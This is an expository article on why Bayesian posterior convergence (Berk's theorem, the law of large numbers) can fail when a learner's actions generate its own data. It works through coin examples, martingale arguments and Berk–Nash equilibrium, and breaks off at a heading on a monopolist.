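# Why the law of large numbers fails when beliefs and strategic behaviour feed back into each other during learning

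## How a Bayesian learns from independent data

A Bayesian learner starts with several candidate models of a process, assigns each a probability, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. In the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians showed that when the learner only observes, nearly all the probability ends up on the models that fit best, under fairly mild conditions. Economists and game theorists later studied learners whose actions affect the data. For example, a firm learning about demand sees sales only at the prices it chose, and it chose them because of what it already believed. The classical argument does not carry over to that firm. To explain why, this section sets out the argument for a learner who only observes.

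The starting point is the law of large numbers. If observations Y_1, Y_2, … are independent and all follow one distribution with mean m, then with probability one their average (Y_1 + … + Y_t)/t converges to m as t grows. If each observation has variance v, the sum of t of them has variance tv, so the average has variance v/t, which shrinks to zero. This proves a weaker form of the law, in which large errors become improbable, and the with-probability-one form takes more work. A thousand flips of a fair coin give 500 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, while a million flips give 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The typical error in the count grows only like the square root of t, so the error in the share of heads shrinks to zero.

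Independence makes the errors cancel instead of piling up. The single distribution supplies one fixed number m for the average to approach.

### Bayes' rule in exponential form

Let q(y) be the true probability of outcome y (or its density, if outcomes are continuous). The learner does not know q, but has a set Θ of models, and model θ gives outcome y the probability q_θ(y). The prior μ_0(θ) is the learner's probability for model θ before any data. After t observations, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the model gave to the data, and then rescales so that everything sums to one:

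μ_t(θ) ∝ μ_0(θ) × q_θ(Y_1) × … × q_θ(Y_t)

The result, μ_t, is the posterior. Dividing every model's weight by the same number changes nothing after rescaling, so divide by q(Y_1) × … × q(Y_t), the probability of the data under the truth. This gives the form that Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, take as their starting point:

μ_t(θ) ∝ μ_0(θ) × exp(−t × L_t(θ)), where L_t(θ) = (1/t) × Σ log[q(Y_i)/q_θ(Y_i)]

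L_t(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. The learner cannot compute it without knowing q, but does not need to, because q cancels when the learner compares any two models.

The prior now enters once, as a fixed factor, while the data sit in an exponent multiplied by t. And L_t(θ) is an average. Each of its terms depends on a single observation, so if the observations are independent and share a distribution, the terms do too, and the law of large numbers applies. The limit is the expected log-likelihood ratio under the truth,

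K(θ) = E[log(q(Y)/q_θ(Y))],

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the truth. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and positive otherwise. The proof takes one line: the logarithm is concave, so the expected value of log(q_θ/q) is at most the logarithm of the expected value of q_θ/q, and that expected value is the sum of q_θ over all outcomes, which is 1.

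KL divergence measures how badly a model fits, but it is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the model and the truth can change it. A model that gives heads probability 0.25 has a divergence of 0.144 from a true 0.5 coin; if the two are swapped, the divergence is 0.131. A model whose parameter is closer to the true one can also have a larger divergence. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, a model with probability 0.99 is closer than one with 0.8, but its divergence is 0.144 rather than 0.037. The 0.99 model fits worse because it gives tails a probability of 0.01, when tails come up one time in ten.

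A set of models is correctly specified if one of them matches the true distribution, so that the smallest KL divergence K is zero. If none does, the set is misspecified, and the smallest K is typically positive. In either case, the best-fitting models are those with the smallest K. The definition of correct specification is stricter where actions matter. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026), a single parameter has to match the truth under every action the agent could take.

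### Berk's theorem

Suppose first that there are finitely many models, each with positive prior probability, and that no model rules out an outcome that can happen. Let θ* be a best-fitting model and θ a worse one. Their posterior odds are

μ_t(θ)/μ_t(θ*) = [μ_0(θ)/μ_0(θ*)] × exp(−t × [L_t(θ) − L_t(θ*)])

By the law of large numbers, the difference in the inner bracket converges to K(θ) − K(θ*), a positive constant. The exponent therefore falls to minus infinity at a steady rate, and the odds shrink exponentially. Since there are finitely many worse models, their total probability goes to zero. The lecture slides *Consistency of Bayesian Learning* go through this proof line by line, first for a learner whose set contains the true model and then for one whose set does not. The second proof is almost the same as the first, but it uses a best-fitting model instead of the true one as the point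 of comparison, and the expected log-likelihood ratio is still negative.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which may contain more than one point. Misspecification changes where the posterior concentrates, but the learner becomes just as sure as with a correct model.

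With a continuum of models, the argument needs two more conditions. The averages L_t(θ) must converge uniformly in θ, since otherwise, at every t, some poorly fitting model could happen to fit the data well. The prior must also put positive probability near the best-fitting models, or the posterior cannot concentrate there. Esponda and Pouzo get uniform convergence by assuming a closed and bounded parameter set, likelihoods that are continuous in θ, and a limit on how large likelihood ratios can get. They meet the condition on the prior by assuming that its density is bounded away from zero. For any closed set C of models that contains no best-fitting one, let ρ be the gap between the smallest KL divergence in C and the smallest overall. Then the posterior probability of C falls roughly like exp(−ρt). Their proof sketch gives only half that rate, because it compares C with all models whose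 excess divergence is under ρ/2. Comparing C with a smaller neighbourhood of the best-fitting models gives any rate below ρ.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's theorem to models with infinitely many parameters. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, show that on every sequence of outcomes, however improbable, the posterior concentrates on models that come close to minimising KL divergence from the empirical distribution, meaning the shares of each outcome observed so far. For a coin with a share h of heads in t flips, the log-likelihood of model θ is t × [h log θ + (1 − h) log(1 − θ)], so the posterior depends on the data only through h and t. Chance matters only in the next step, where the law of large numbers makes the empirical distribution converge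 to the true one. Combining the two steps gives a rate of convergence for Berk's theorem.

### A fair coin and four wrong hypotheses

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and a learner who considers only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the probability of heads, θ. The KL divergence of model θ is −½ log(4θ(1 − θ)). The last column is for 1,000 flips with 500 heads and equal prior probabilities.

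| Model's probability of heads | KL divergence | Odds in favour of 0.6 over this model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | about e^123 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | about e^67 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | about e^490 |

The factor e^67 is about 10^29, so after 1,000 flips of a fair coin the learner is practically certain that the coin favours heads by 60 to 40.

This result doesn't depend on getting exactly 500 heads in 1,000 flips. Each head in place of a tail raises the log odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by about 1.25, and the number of heads has a standard deviation of about 16, so the log odds are 67, give or take 20. The data favour 0.3 only if there are 446 heads or fewer, which happens in fewer than one run in two thousand. After 10,000 flips the log odds are about 668, give or take 63, and a reversal is practically impossible. The total gap in fit grows in proportion to the number of flips t,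 while the noise grows only like the square root of t, so any fixed positive average gap per flip eventually outweighs the noise.

### When two models tie

Suppose the learner now considers only 0.25 and 0.75. Both have divergence 0.144, so the gap is zero. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.25 by three, and each head divides them by three. The log odds therefore equal the prior log odds plus log 3 times the lead of tails over heads, and that lead is a random walk with no drift.

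With probability one, such a walk reaches every positive and every negative value infinitely often. The posterior probability of the hypothesis 0.25 therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1 and arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, whatever the prior. Berk's 1966 paper already had an example in which the posterior fails to converge in any sense, and Esponda and Pouzo trace the coin version to that paper. The lecture slides add a third hypothesis of 0.1 to the tied pair. Its posterior probability falls to zero exponentially fast, while the lead keeps switching between the other two.

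The law of large numbers still holds here, since the average log-likelihood ratio between the two models converges to zero. But the posterior depends on t times that average, a quantity of order √t whose sign never settles. Starting from even odds, a lead of five flips pushes the learner past 99% confidence. The lead is at least that large in about 87% of runs after 1,000 flips, and in more than 99% after a million. Someone who checked the learner's beliefs at a single late date would almost certainly find a firm conviction, and could not tell from it that it was temporary.

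Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, regards this as a defect of Bayesian inference. Autzen compares the hypothesis that the coin favours heads by at least some margin with the hypothesis that it favours tails by at least the same margin, each spreading its probability evenly over the allowed values. As the flips accumulate, the posterior probability of either hypothesis is near 0 in half of all runs and near 1 in the other half. Autzen thinks the posterior should approach one half for each, since both hypotheses are equally wrong. That objection is reasonable if a posterior measures how plausible a model is in absolute terms. But a posterior only compares the models on offer, and at any given moment the observed flips fit one of them much better. The problem disappears if one hypothesis is even slightly closer to the truth, because the posterior then converges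 on it.

A different kind of tie arises when several parameter values make identical predictions. The data then never change the odds between them, and Berk's theorem does not select among them. Jin shows that when there is a continuum of such values, the posterior still makes a selection. In Jin's example, a worker explains a stalled career by two unknowns, ability q and circumstances c, each between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²], where d is a constant strictly between 0 and 1. It is zero along the whole line q = 0 (no ability, any circumstances) and at the single point q = c = d (some ability, exactly cancelled by circumstances). Near the line, the divergence stays below a small ε as long as q is small enough, which has prior probability proportional to √ε. Near the point, both q and c must be close to d, which has prior probability proportional to ε. After t observations,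 the models not yet ruled out are those with divergence of order 1/t or less, so the odds in favour of the line grow like √t. The worker ends up blaming ability alone, although the other explanation fits equally well. Jin's general theorem measures this effect by the local learning coefficient, which here is the power of ε (½ for the line, 1 for the point). The posterior concentrates where this coefficient is smallest, but it does so much more slowly than it eliminates worse-fitting models, whose weight falls exponentially.

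### Convergence under the learner's prior and under the true process

Both the law of large numbers and Berk's theorem hold "with probability one", and it matters whose probability that is. An older way to prove convergence uses the learner's own probability.

In 1949 the probabilist Joseph Doob considered the case where the model θ is drawn from the learner's prior and independent data are then generated from that model. In this case the posterior probability of any set of models is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next observation, given the data so far, equals its current value. In the example of the tied coins, suppose the learner currently gives probability 0.75 to the model in which heads has probability 0.25. The learner's probability of heads on the next flip is then 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Heads would lower the 0.75 to 0.5 and tails would raise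 it to 0.9, so its expected value after the flip is 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.75. Bounded martingales converge with probability one, so the learner expects its beliefs to converge.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) proves that if different parameter values give different distributions, and some technical measurability conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the truth for every parameter value in a set with prior probability 1. The martingale property shows that beliefs converge, and Miller uses the law of large numbers to show that they converge to the truth. In an infinite sample, the share of observations that land in any given set equals that set's true probability, and those probabilities together identify θ.

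The conditions are weak, but the exceptions can matter. *On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) gives an example in which the parameter θ is at least 1 and less than 2. If θ = 1, observations are uniform between 0 and 1; otherwise they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. The prior is uniform. When the true value is θ = 1, every observation falls below 1, as we would also expect if θ were close to 2, and the Bayesian estimate converges to 2. This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because the prior gives the single point θ = 1 zero probability. Giving that point positive prior probability fixes the problem.

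Miller concedes that nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular parameter value is among the exceptions, but points out that for ordinary finite-dimensional models a well-spread prior confines them to a set of zero volume. Belot (2013) is harsher in *Bayesian Orgulity*, arguing that the theory makes a kind of arrogance compulsory, because a Bayesian must be certain of reaching the truth even on problems designed so that failure is typical. This complaint has little practical weight for coins and dice, because with finitely many possible outcomes the learner converges at exactly those hypotheses whose every neighbourhood has positive prior probability. It has much more weight when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

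Doob's theorem guarantees nothing for a misspecified learner, because its "probability one" refers to the mixture of models weighted by the prior, and the real data do not come from that mixture. In the example with 0.25 and 0.75, the learner is certain that the share of heads will settle at one of those two numbers and that beliefs will settle with it. In fact, with probability one, the share settles at one half and beliefs never settle. The martingale calculation also fails, because under the fair coin a belief of 0.75 has an expected value of 0.7 tomorrow. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives the general reason. Any two distinct ergodic processes (roughly, processes whose long-run averages are the same on almost every run) put their probability on separate sets of infinite sequences, so certainty under one implies nothing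 about the other.

Schwartz therefore fixed the true parameter and studied the posterior under the data it generates. The posterior concentrates near the truth if two conditions hold. First, within every neighbourhood of the true parameter, the prior must give positive probability to models with arbitrarily small KL divergence. Second, there must be a statistical test that separates the truth from all models outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly. The uniform example fails the second condition because models with θ near 2 can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution. Schwartz's theorem assumes a correctly specified set of models. Berk's theorem is the counterpart for a misspecified set, and it also holds under the true process.

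### Where the proofs use independence and a fixed distribution

Doob's martingale step uses neither assumption, because beliefs are a martingale under the learner's own probabilities no matter how the data depend on one another. The next step, inferring the parameter from the long-run shares, uses both.

Berk's argument needs the data to be independent and identically distributed at the step where L_t(θ) converges to K(θ). Independence makes the fluctuations cancel. The common distribution keeps K(θ) constant over time, so the ranking of models does not change and a constant gap between models can be multiplied by t. Without a stable ranking, there is no fixed set of best-fitting models for the posterior to approach.

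A Bayesian can also learn from some kinds of dependent data. Schwartz remarked that the 1965 proof uses independence to obtain a strong law of large numbers and the exponential separation of the truth from its rivals, and that similar results follow for weakly dependent data that have analogues of both. Shalizi replaces independence with the requirement that each model's average log-likelihood ratio converge to a constant, its divergence rate. Shalizi's running example is a binary process in which the ones come in blocks of even length. No finite stretch of ones is enough to tell whether the next symbol must be another one, so the data have unlimited memory. The learner's models are Markov chains, whose next symbol depends on only a fixed number of past symbols. Every model is therefore wrong, but under further conditions tying the prior to the process, the posterior still concentrates where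 the divergence rate is smallest.

The argument requires the limit to be constant. This is guaranteed if the learner's actions are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but not if the learner chooses actions based on current beliefs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) applies Berk's theorem directly to the case of independent actions.

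## What changes when the learner's choices produce the data

Berk's theorem still holds when the learner's actions are independent draws from one distribution, because each pair of action and outcome is then also an independent draw. The pairs are not independent when a firm sets prices based on past sales, because those sales shape its belief, the belief leads to today's price, and the price affects today's sales.

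After t observations, the learner holds the posterior μ_t and takes an action x_{t+1} that depends on it. The outcome Y_{t+1} has distribution Q(· | x_{t+1}). The learner then updates μ_t to μ_{t+1} by Bayes' rule and chooses its next action based on μ_{t+1}. These steps repeat in each period, and Esponda and Pouzo describe them as a feedback loop between actions and beliefs. The data are endogenous, meaning that their distribution depends on actions the learner chose in light of earlier data. The environment itself never changes, since Q always assigns the same distribution to the same action. If only one action is available, the loop has no effect, and Jin treats learning from independent observations as this special case.

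Bayes' rule keeps the exponential form it had for a passive observer. Model θ now gives outcome y the probability q_θ(y | x) after action x, and the posterior weight of θ is its prior weight times exp(−t × L_t(θ)), where

L_t(θ) = (1/t) × Σ log[q(Y_i | x_i)/q_θ(Y_i | x_i)]

The learner picks x_i from what it already knows, so the probability of each choice is the same under every model and cancels out of this formula. A Bayesian therefore needs no correction for having selected its own data.

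The classical argument fails at the next step, which uses the law of large numbers to conclude that L_t(θ) converges to a fixed number K(θ). That step requires independent terms with the same expected value. Here the i-th term depends on the action x_i, which depends on all the earlier outcomes, and the term's expected value varies with the action.

### The martingale law of large numbers

Part of the argument still works if we subtract from each outcome the mean for the action that produced it. Let m(x) be the mean outcome under action x, and let ζ_i = Y_i − m(x_i). Given everything that happened before the outcome, including the choice of x_i, the expected value of ζ_i is zero, which makes ζ_i a martingale difference.

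Martingale differences are uncorrelated even when they are dependent. If i comes before j, then ζ_i is already known when the learner chooses x_j, so the expected value of ζ_i × ζ_j given that past is ζ_i × 0 = 0. The cross terms in the variance of the sum are therefore zero. If v is the largest outcome variance under any action, the sum of t terms has variance at most tv, and their average has variance at most v/t. The bound is the same for independent draws, because its proof uses independence only to remove the cross terms.

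Convergence with probability one takes two more steps. The weighted sum ζ_1 + ζ_2/2 + … + ζ_t/t is a martingale, and its variance never exceeds v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 1.64v, so it converges with probability one. Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sequences of numbers, then implies that the unweighted average (ζ_1 + … + ζ_t)/t tends to zero.

The result holds for any rule the learner uses to choose. Likewise, a gambler who moves between fair games according to past results will average zero gain in the long run under any system, as long as the stakes stay bounded.

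Since the ζ_i average out, the average outcome gets ever closer to

Σ σ_t(x) × m(x), summed over the actions x,

where σ_t(x) is the share of the first t periods in which the learner took action x. For a passive observer this sum is a single number m. For a learner who acts, it is a weighted average with weights that result from the learner's own choices. These weights are random, they depend on the path that learning took, and they may never settle.

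The shares of periods spent on each action need not settle. One more period changes a share by at most 1/(t + 1), but the steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … add up to infinity, so the shares can keep moving. Suppose that x1 gives an outcome of 1 with probability 3/4 and x2 with probability 1/4, all other outcomes being 0. Someone uses x1 for one period, x2 for the next two, x1 for the next four, and keeps doubling. The share of x1 then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the average outcome between about 0.42 and 0.58. The noise still averages out, but the average outcome has no limit. Such swings can also arise from learning itself, as they do for a learner with three actions in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*.

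The law of large numbers therefore fails under feedback only in the sense that the assumptions of the theorem for independent draws do not hold. A martingale version still applies. It guarantees that the average outcome approaches the average of the conditional means, but not that the average of the conditional means converges. For some learners that average does converge, to the same number in every run, but proving this takes an argument about how the learner behaves.

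### Where beliefs go when the target moves

The same reasoning applies to the log-likelihood ratios used to update beliefs. For each action x, let K(θ, x) be the KL divergence of the model's distribution q_θ(· | x) from the true distribution q(· | x). For a mix of actions σ, let K(θ, σ) be the σ-weighted average of these divergences.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto prove in their Lemma 2 that, whatever the learner's policy, the largest gap between L_t(θ) and K(θ, σ_t) over all models θ tends to zero with probability one. Both quantities may wander forever, but they wander together. (The paper circulated in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2021; Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2022) later published a corrigendum to it.)

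For a single model, the proof again uses the martingale law of large numbers. The i-th log-likelihood ratio minus its expected value given x_i is a martingale difference. That expected value is K(θ, x_i), and the average over the first t periods is K(θ, σ_t), because σ_t(x) is the share of those periods in which the learner chose x. The proof requires the log-likelihood ratios to have finite variance, which the paper ensures by assuming one square-integrable bound for all models.

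The parameter set is closed and bounded, so the proof can cover all models at once by dividing the set into finitely many small neighbourhoods. Within each neighbourhood, the largest log-likelihood ratio in every period gives an upper bound on L_t, and the smallest gives a lower bound. The martingale law applies to both bounds, and continuity keeps them close together. The 2019 text takes absolute values of the individual terms, which would stop positive and negative errors from cancelling, but the argument works with separate upper and lower bounds.

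Lemma 2 allows K(θ, σ_t) to replace L_t(θ) in the exponent of Bayes' rule. Let K*(σ_t) be the smallest divergence of any model given σ_t, and call K(θ, σ_t) − K*(σ_t) the excess divergence of model θ. By Theorem 1 of the same paper, the posterior average of the excess divergence tends to zero with probability one.

The proof compares two groups of models. Once L_t and K(·, σ_t) differ by less than ε/8 everywhere, for a small fixed ε, models with excess divergence above ε have a combined weight of at most about exp(−7εt/8). Models with excess divergence below ε/2 have a combined weight of at least exp(−5εt/8) times their prior probability. The ratio of the first weight to the second shrinks like exp(−εt/4), so the posterior probability of the first group goes to zero.

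This step requires more of the prior than Berk's theorem does. For a passive observer, the set of best-fitting models is fixed, and the prior has to put positive probability near it. Here that set changes with σ_t, and the prior probability near it must stay above the same positive number for every σ_t. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto derive this bound from a prior that gives every open set of models positive probability, using the fact that K is continuous and the set of possible action mixes is closed and bounded.

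Theorem 1 concerns models that nearly minimise the divergence because the posterior can fail to concentrate on the best-fitting model. Suppose that θ_1 fits better than θ_2 at every date but that its advantage shrinks over time. The log odds in favour of θ_1 are roughly t times the gap in divergence, plus noise of order √t. If the gap is 2/t, it adds only 2 to the log odds at every date, and the noise soon exceeds it. Theorem 1 still holds, because a model whose excess divergence vanishes contributes almost nothing to the posterior average of that excess.

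When σ_t converges to some σ, the complication matters less, and the posterior concentrates on the models that fit best given σ. Esponda and Pouzo state this as a lemma, which describes beliefs once behaviour has settled but does not help determine whether it settles. Theorem 1 is more useful for that purpose because it ties beliefs to σ_t at every late date, including on paths where σ_t never converges.

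### A learner who undoes its own evidence

The actions x1 and x2 above come from an example in the same paper. An outcome of 1 has probability 3/4 under x1 and 1/4 under x2, but the learner is convinced that its action makes no difference. Each of its models is a single number θ, the probability of a 1 under either action, and its prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. After t outcomes, the learner's probability that the next outcome is a 1 is (1 + number of ones)/(2 + t), which is above one half exactly when it has seen more ones than zeros. Its next action therefore depends only on the lead of ones over zeros. If the lead is zero, it tosses a fair coin to choose an action.

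Suppose that x2 pays off when the outcome is 1, and x1 pays off when it is 0. The learner takes x2 after seeing more ones than zeros, which makes ones rarer, and takes x1 after seeing more zeros, which makes ones more common. Whenever the two counts differ, the gap between them shrinks with probability 3/4 and grows with probability 1/4.

In the long run, the lead is zero in one third of periods and between −2 and 2 in 25 out of 27. The average outcome therefore converges to 1/2, the posterior concentrates on θ = 1/2, and the share of each action tends to 1/2. But the actions never settle, because the lead keeps crossing zero.

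The average converges faster here than for a fair coin. After 10,000 rounds, the lead has a standard deviation of 100 for a fair coin and about 1.4 for this learner. Noise still accumulates, and by then the sum of the martingale differences has a standard deviation of about 43. But a surplus of ones makes the learner choose x2 more often, which cancels the surplus.

The learner's belief is still wrong in a way that costs it money. It expects to win about half the time, but each action wins only one time in four, because x1 usually produces ones and x2 usually produces zeros. A table of outcomes by action would show this difference, but none of the learner's models allows the outcome probabilities to depend on the action, so updating by Bayes' rule never uses it.

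A small change to the example shows why Theorem 1 is stated for nearly best-fitting models. Suppose the learner considers only θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4, with equal prior probabilities. Its choices depend on the lead as before, and the odds in favour of 3/4 are 3 raised to the power of the lead. Whenever the learner has used one action more often than the other, one model fits strictly better. Yet the posterior never concentrates on either model, because the difference in fit tends to zero along with the imbalance between the actions.

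The passive learner weighing the same two hypotheses about a fair coin also never settled, but at any late date it was almost certainly convinced of one of them. The learner with self-correcting feedback is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other in fewer than 1% of periods. The martingale law applies to both learners, and for both the hypotheses tie in the limit. Their beliefs behave differently because the second learner's own actions create a drift.

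### A learner who confirms its own evidence

Suppose the payoffs are reversed, so that x1 pays off when the outcome is 1 and x2 pays off when it is 0, and the prior is again uniform. A learner who has seen more ones takes x1, which produces more ones, and a learner who has seen more zeros takes x2, which produces more zeros. The lead now moves away from zero with probability 3/4, so the feedback is self-reinforcing.

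Let r be the probability that a lead of +1 ever returns to zero. With probability 1/4 it does so in the next period. With probability 3/4 it rises to +2, and to return it must then get back to +1 and from there to zero, which has probability r². So r = 1/4 + (3/4)r², which has solutions 1/3 and 1. The upward drift rules out 1, so r = 1/3. Each time the lead leaves zero, it has a two-thirds chance of never coming back, so with probability one it eventually leaves for good.

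From then on the learner repeats one action, and the outcomes that follow are independent draws. The average outcome tends to 3/4 if the last departure was upwards and to 1/4 if it was downwards. By symmetry each limit has probability 1/2, and the average never tends to 1/2. Early outcomes have a lasting effect, and the first one matches the eventual side in five runs out of six.

Before learning starts, every Y_t equals 1 with probability exactly 1/2, again by symmetry, so the outcomes all have the same distribution, with mean 1/2. An experimenter who ran a thousand copies of the learner and averaged their outcomes in period 10,000 would get a number close to 1/2, but hardly any single copy would have a long-run average near 1/2. The outcomes are so dependent that the variance of their average tends to 1/16 instead of zero. The distance between the average outcome and Σ σ_t(x) × m(x) still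 tends to zero, but σ_t goes to one extreme in half the runs and to the other extreme in the rest.

This learner ends up correctly predicting the results of the action it keeps taking. If it settles on x1, it expects a 1 with probability 3/4, and it wins three times out of four. It is wrong only about x2, which it believes would also give ones with probability 3/4, and it never takes x2 again, so it doesn't find out. Beliefs and actions that sustain each other in this way form a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

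Economic models include both self-correcting and self-reinforcing feedback. In the pricing problem that Esponda and Pouzo analyse, a firm that always charges one of its two prices comes to believe that the other would earn more, whichever price it charges, so its behaviour is self-correcting. Their example of self-reinforcement is a buyer who offers a price for goods of unknown value. Sellers of better goods hold out for more money, so a higher offer brings in better goods on average. A buyer who ignores this selection takes the better goods as a sign that all goods are worth more, and raises the offer again.

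Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto prove that when actions and beliefs reinforce each other, the learner's action converges with probability one to a single action. They assume that a single number between 0 and 1 indexes the models, that each mix of actions has one best-fitting model, and that higher actions lead to higher beliefs and higher beliefs to higher actions. They also assume that each action the learner could settle on stays uniquely optimal when the action frequencies change slightly. This last condition typically holds.

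One learner can be subject to both kinds of feedback. In another of the paper's examples, outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 under action x0 and mean 1 under action x1, and the learner again believes that its action does not affect outcomes. Its best-fitting belief about the mean is the share of its past choices that were x1. It chooses x1 if it believes the mean lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and x0 otherwise. Near 2/3 the feedback is self-correcting, because a slightly lower belief leads to x1, which raises the belief, and a slightly higher one leads to x0, which lowers it. Near 1/3 the feedback is self-reinforcing, so beliefs on either side move away from 1/3. In the long run the belief converges to 2/3 or to 0.

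### Dependent data and correlated regressors

Dependence between observations does not by itself create these problems. In Shalizi's work, the posterior can still concentrate when the data are dependent, but the observer is passive, and a single process generates the data whatever the observer thinks. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, explain that they cannot apply the results of Berk and Shalizi to a learner who acts, because when the learner updates its belief, it changes its action and therefore the distribution of the next signal. They still prove convergence for a class of such learners, using a version of the law of large numbers and an analysis of how the learner's belief drifts.

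Shalizi requires each model's average log-likelihood ratio to tend to a constant. For the self-correcting learner, the average for the model θ = 0.6 tends to 0.151 on almost every run, so this model meets the condition. But proving this requires knowing that the actions balance out, which is itself in question. For the self-reinforcing learner, the same average tends to 0.050 on half the runs and to 0.253 on the other half, so the condition fails.

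A limit that varies between runs can also arise without feedback, for example if a single coin toss at the start decides which process the observer will watch. Endogenous data are different because the learner's prior affects them. If the self-reinforcing learner has a prior equivalent to having already seen two ones, it starts from an effective lead of +2, and the probability that the average outcome tends to 3/4 rises from 1/2 to 17/18. For a passive observer of independent coin flips, the same prior would change the early beliefs but not the flips.

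"Endogenous" has another meaning in econometrics, where it describes an explanatory variable that is correlated with the error term. Suppose sales are α + βx + ε, where x is spending on advertising and ε is a random shock. If the firm spends more in weeks when it already knows demand will be high, x and ε are correlated. The shock no longer has mean zero given the spending, and a regression of sales on spending gives the wrong slope however much data there is.

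In the learning loop, the learner chooses each action before that period's shock occurs, so the two are independent. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a Bayesian who learns α and β while choosing x, and they stress that the difficulty "is not the conventional endogeneity of a regressor". Past shocks do affect later actions. For example, if a firm has a lucky week while spending more than its past average, its estimate of β rises and it spends more the next week. But the product of x and ε is still a martingale difference, so its average tends to zero as long as spending stays bounded.

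Their learner's model is also correctly specified, unlike the one in the two-action example. Yet under mild conditions the learner generally fails to learn the true parameters, because the actions vary too little to separate α from β.

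## Steady states: Berk–Nash equilibrium

The models that fit best depend on the learner's mix of actions, and that mix depends on the learner's beliefs, so an analyst can no longer predict long-run beliefs from the true distribution alone. The analyst can still look for a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the fixed point of actions and beliefs that Esponda and Pouzo defined in 2016.

Let σ be a distribution over actions. It is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over models such that

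1. every action that has positive probability under σ maximises the learner's expected payoff under μ, and
2. μ gives positive probability only to models that minimise K(θ, σ), the divergence from the data that σ itself generates.

For learners who think their action makes no difference, the best-fitting model is the average outcome, θ = 1/4 + s/2, where s is the share of their actions that are x1 and the rest are x2. The self-reinforcing learner, who wins with x1 when the outcome is 1 and with x2 when it is 0, has three equilibria under this definition. At s = 1 the belief is 3/4 and x1 looks better. At s = 0 the belief is 1/4 and x2 looks better. At s = 1/2 both actions look equally good, so an even mix is optimal. The self-correcting learner, with the opposite payoffs, has only the even mix as an equilibrium.

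With finitely many actions, an equilibrium always exists under the continuity assumptions the theory already makes. The proof matches each pair of an action mix σ and a belief μ with every mix of the actions that are optimal under μ, and with every belief over the models that best fit under σ. The set of these mixes and the set of these beliefs are both convex, and they vary with σ and μ as Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires. The theorem then gives a pair that belongs to its own match, which is an equilibrium. That equilibrium may have to mix more than one action.

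### If behaviour settles, it settles on an equilibrium

Suppose that from some period on the learner always takes action x. The share of periods in which the learner takes x then converges to one, so the posterior concentrates on the models that best fit the data from x. If several models tie, the posterior may keep moving among them. But the set of possible beliefs is compact, so along some sequence of dates the posterior converges to a limit μ*, which puts all its weight on best-fitting models. At each of those dates, x had an expected payoff at least as high as any other action. Expected payoffs vary continuously with beliefs, so x is also optimal at μ*. Therefore x meets both conditions of the definition and is an equilibrium.

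The learner may instead keep switching actions, so that only the shares of the actions converge, to some σ. Each action with a positive share is optimal at infinitely many dates, so the argument above gives a belief that justifies it, but this belief may differ between actions. Esponda and Pouzo get a single belief that justifies them all by assuming weak identification, which means that all models that best fit σ make the same predictions for every action with a positive share. Suppose belief μ_1 justifies x1 and belief μ_2 justifies x2. Under weak identification, each action has the same expected payoff under both beliefs. Since x1 is at least as good as x2 under μ_1, and x2 is at least as good as x1 under μ_2, the two payoffs are equal. So μ_1 makes x2 optimal too, and a single belief justifies every action with a positive share.

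These learners consider only the current payoff. A patient learner might accept a lower payoff now to learn something, but in a steady state with weak identification, its action also maximizes its current payoff. It expects to learn nothing new from the actions it already takes, and information from any other action cannot have negative value. So if it prefers not to switch, its current action must have at least as high an immediate payoff.

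The argument is less general when something other than beliefs, such as a saver's wealth, carries over from one period to the next. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the definition to such problems by also requiring the distribution of states to stay the same from one period to the next. The step about patient learners fails in these problems because the state changes along with the belief, so an update can lower the value of the future. The limit result still holds if the learner believes that the state does not carry over, if the data determine the learner's beliefs whatever actions it takes, or if every state keeps recurring.

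These results all show that if the learner settles down, it must be at an equilibrium, but they do not show that it settles down at all. The self-reinforcing learner has an equilibrium at the even mix but, with probability one, never settles there. The concept is still useful because an analyst can find the candidate steady states by solving two conditions, without following beliefs through time.

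### A monopolist with the wrong demand curves

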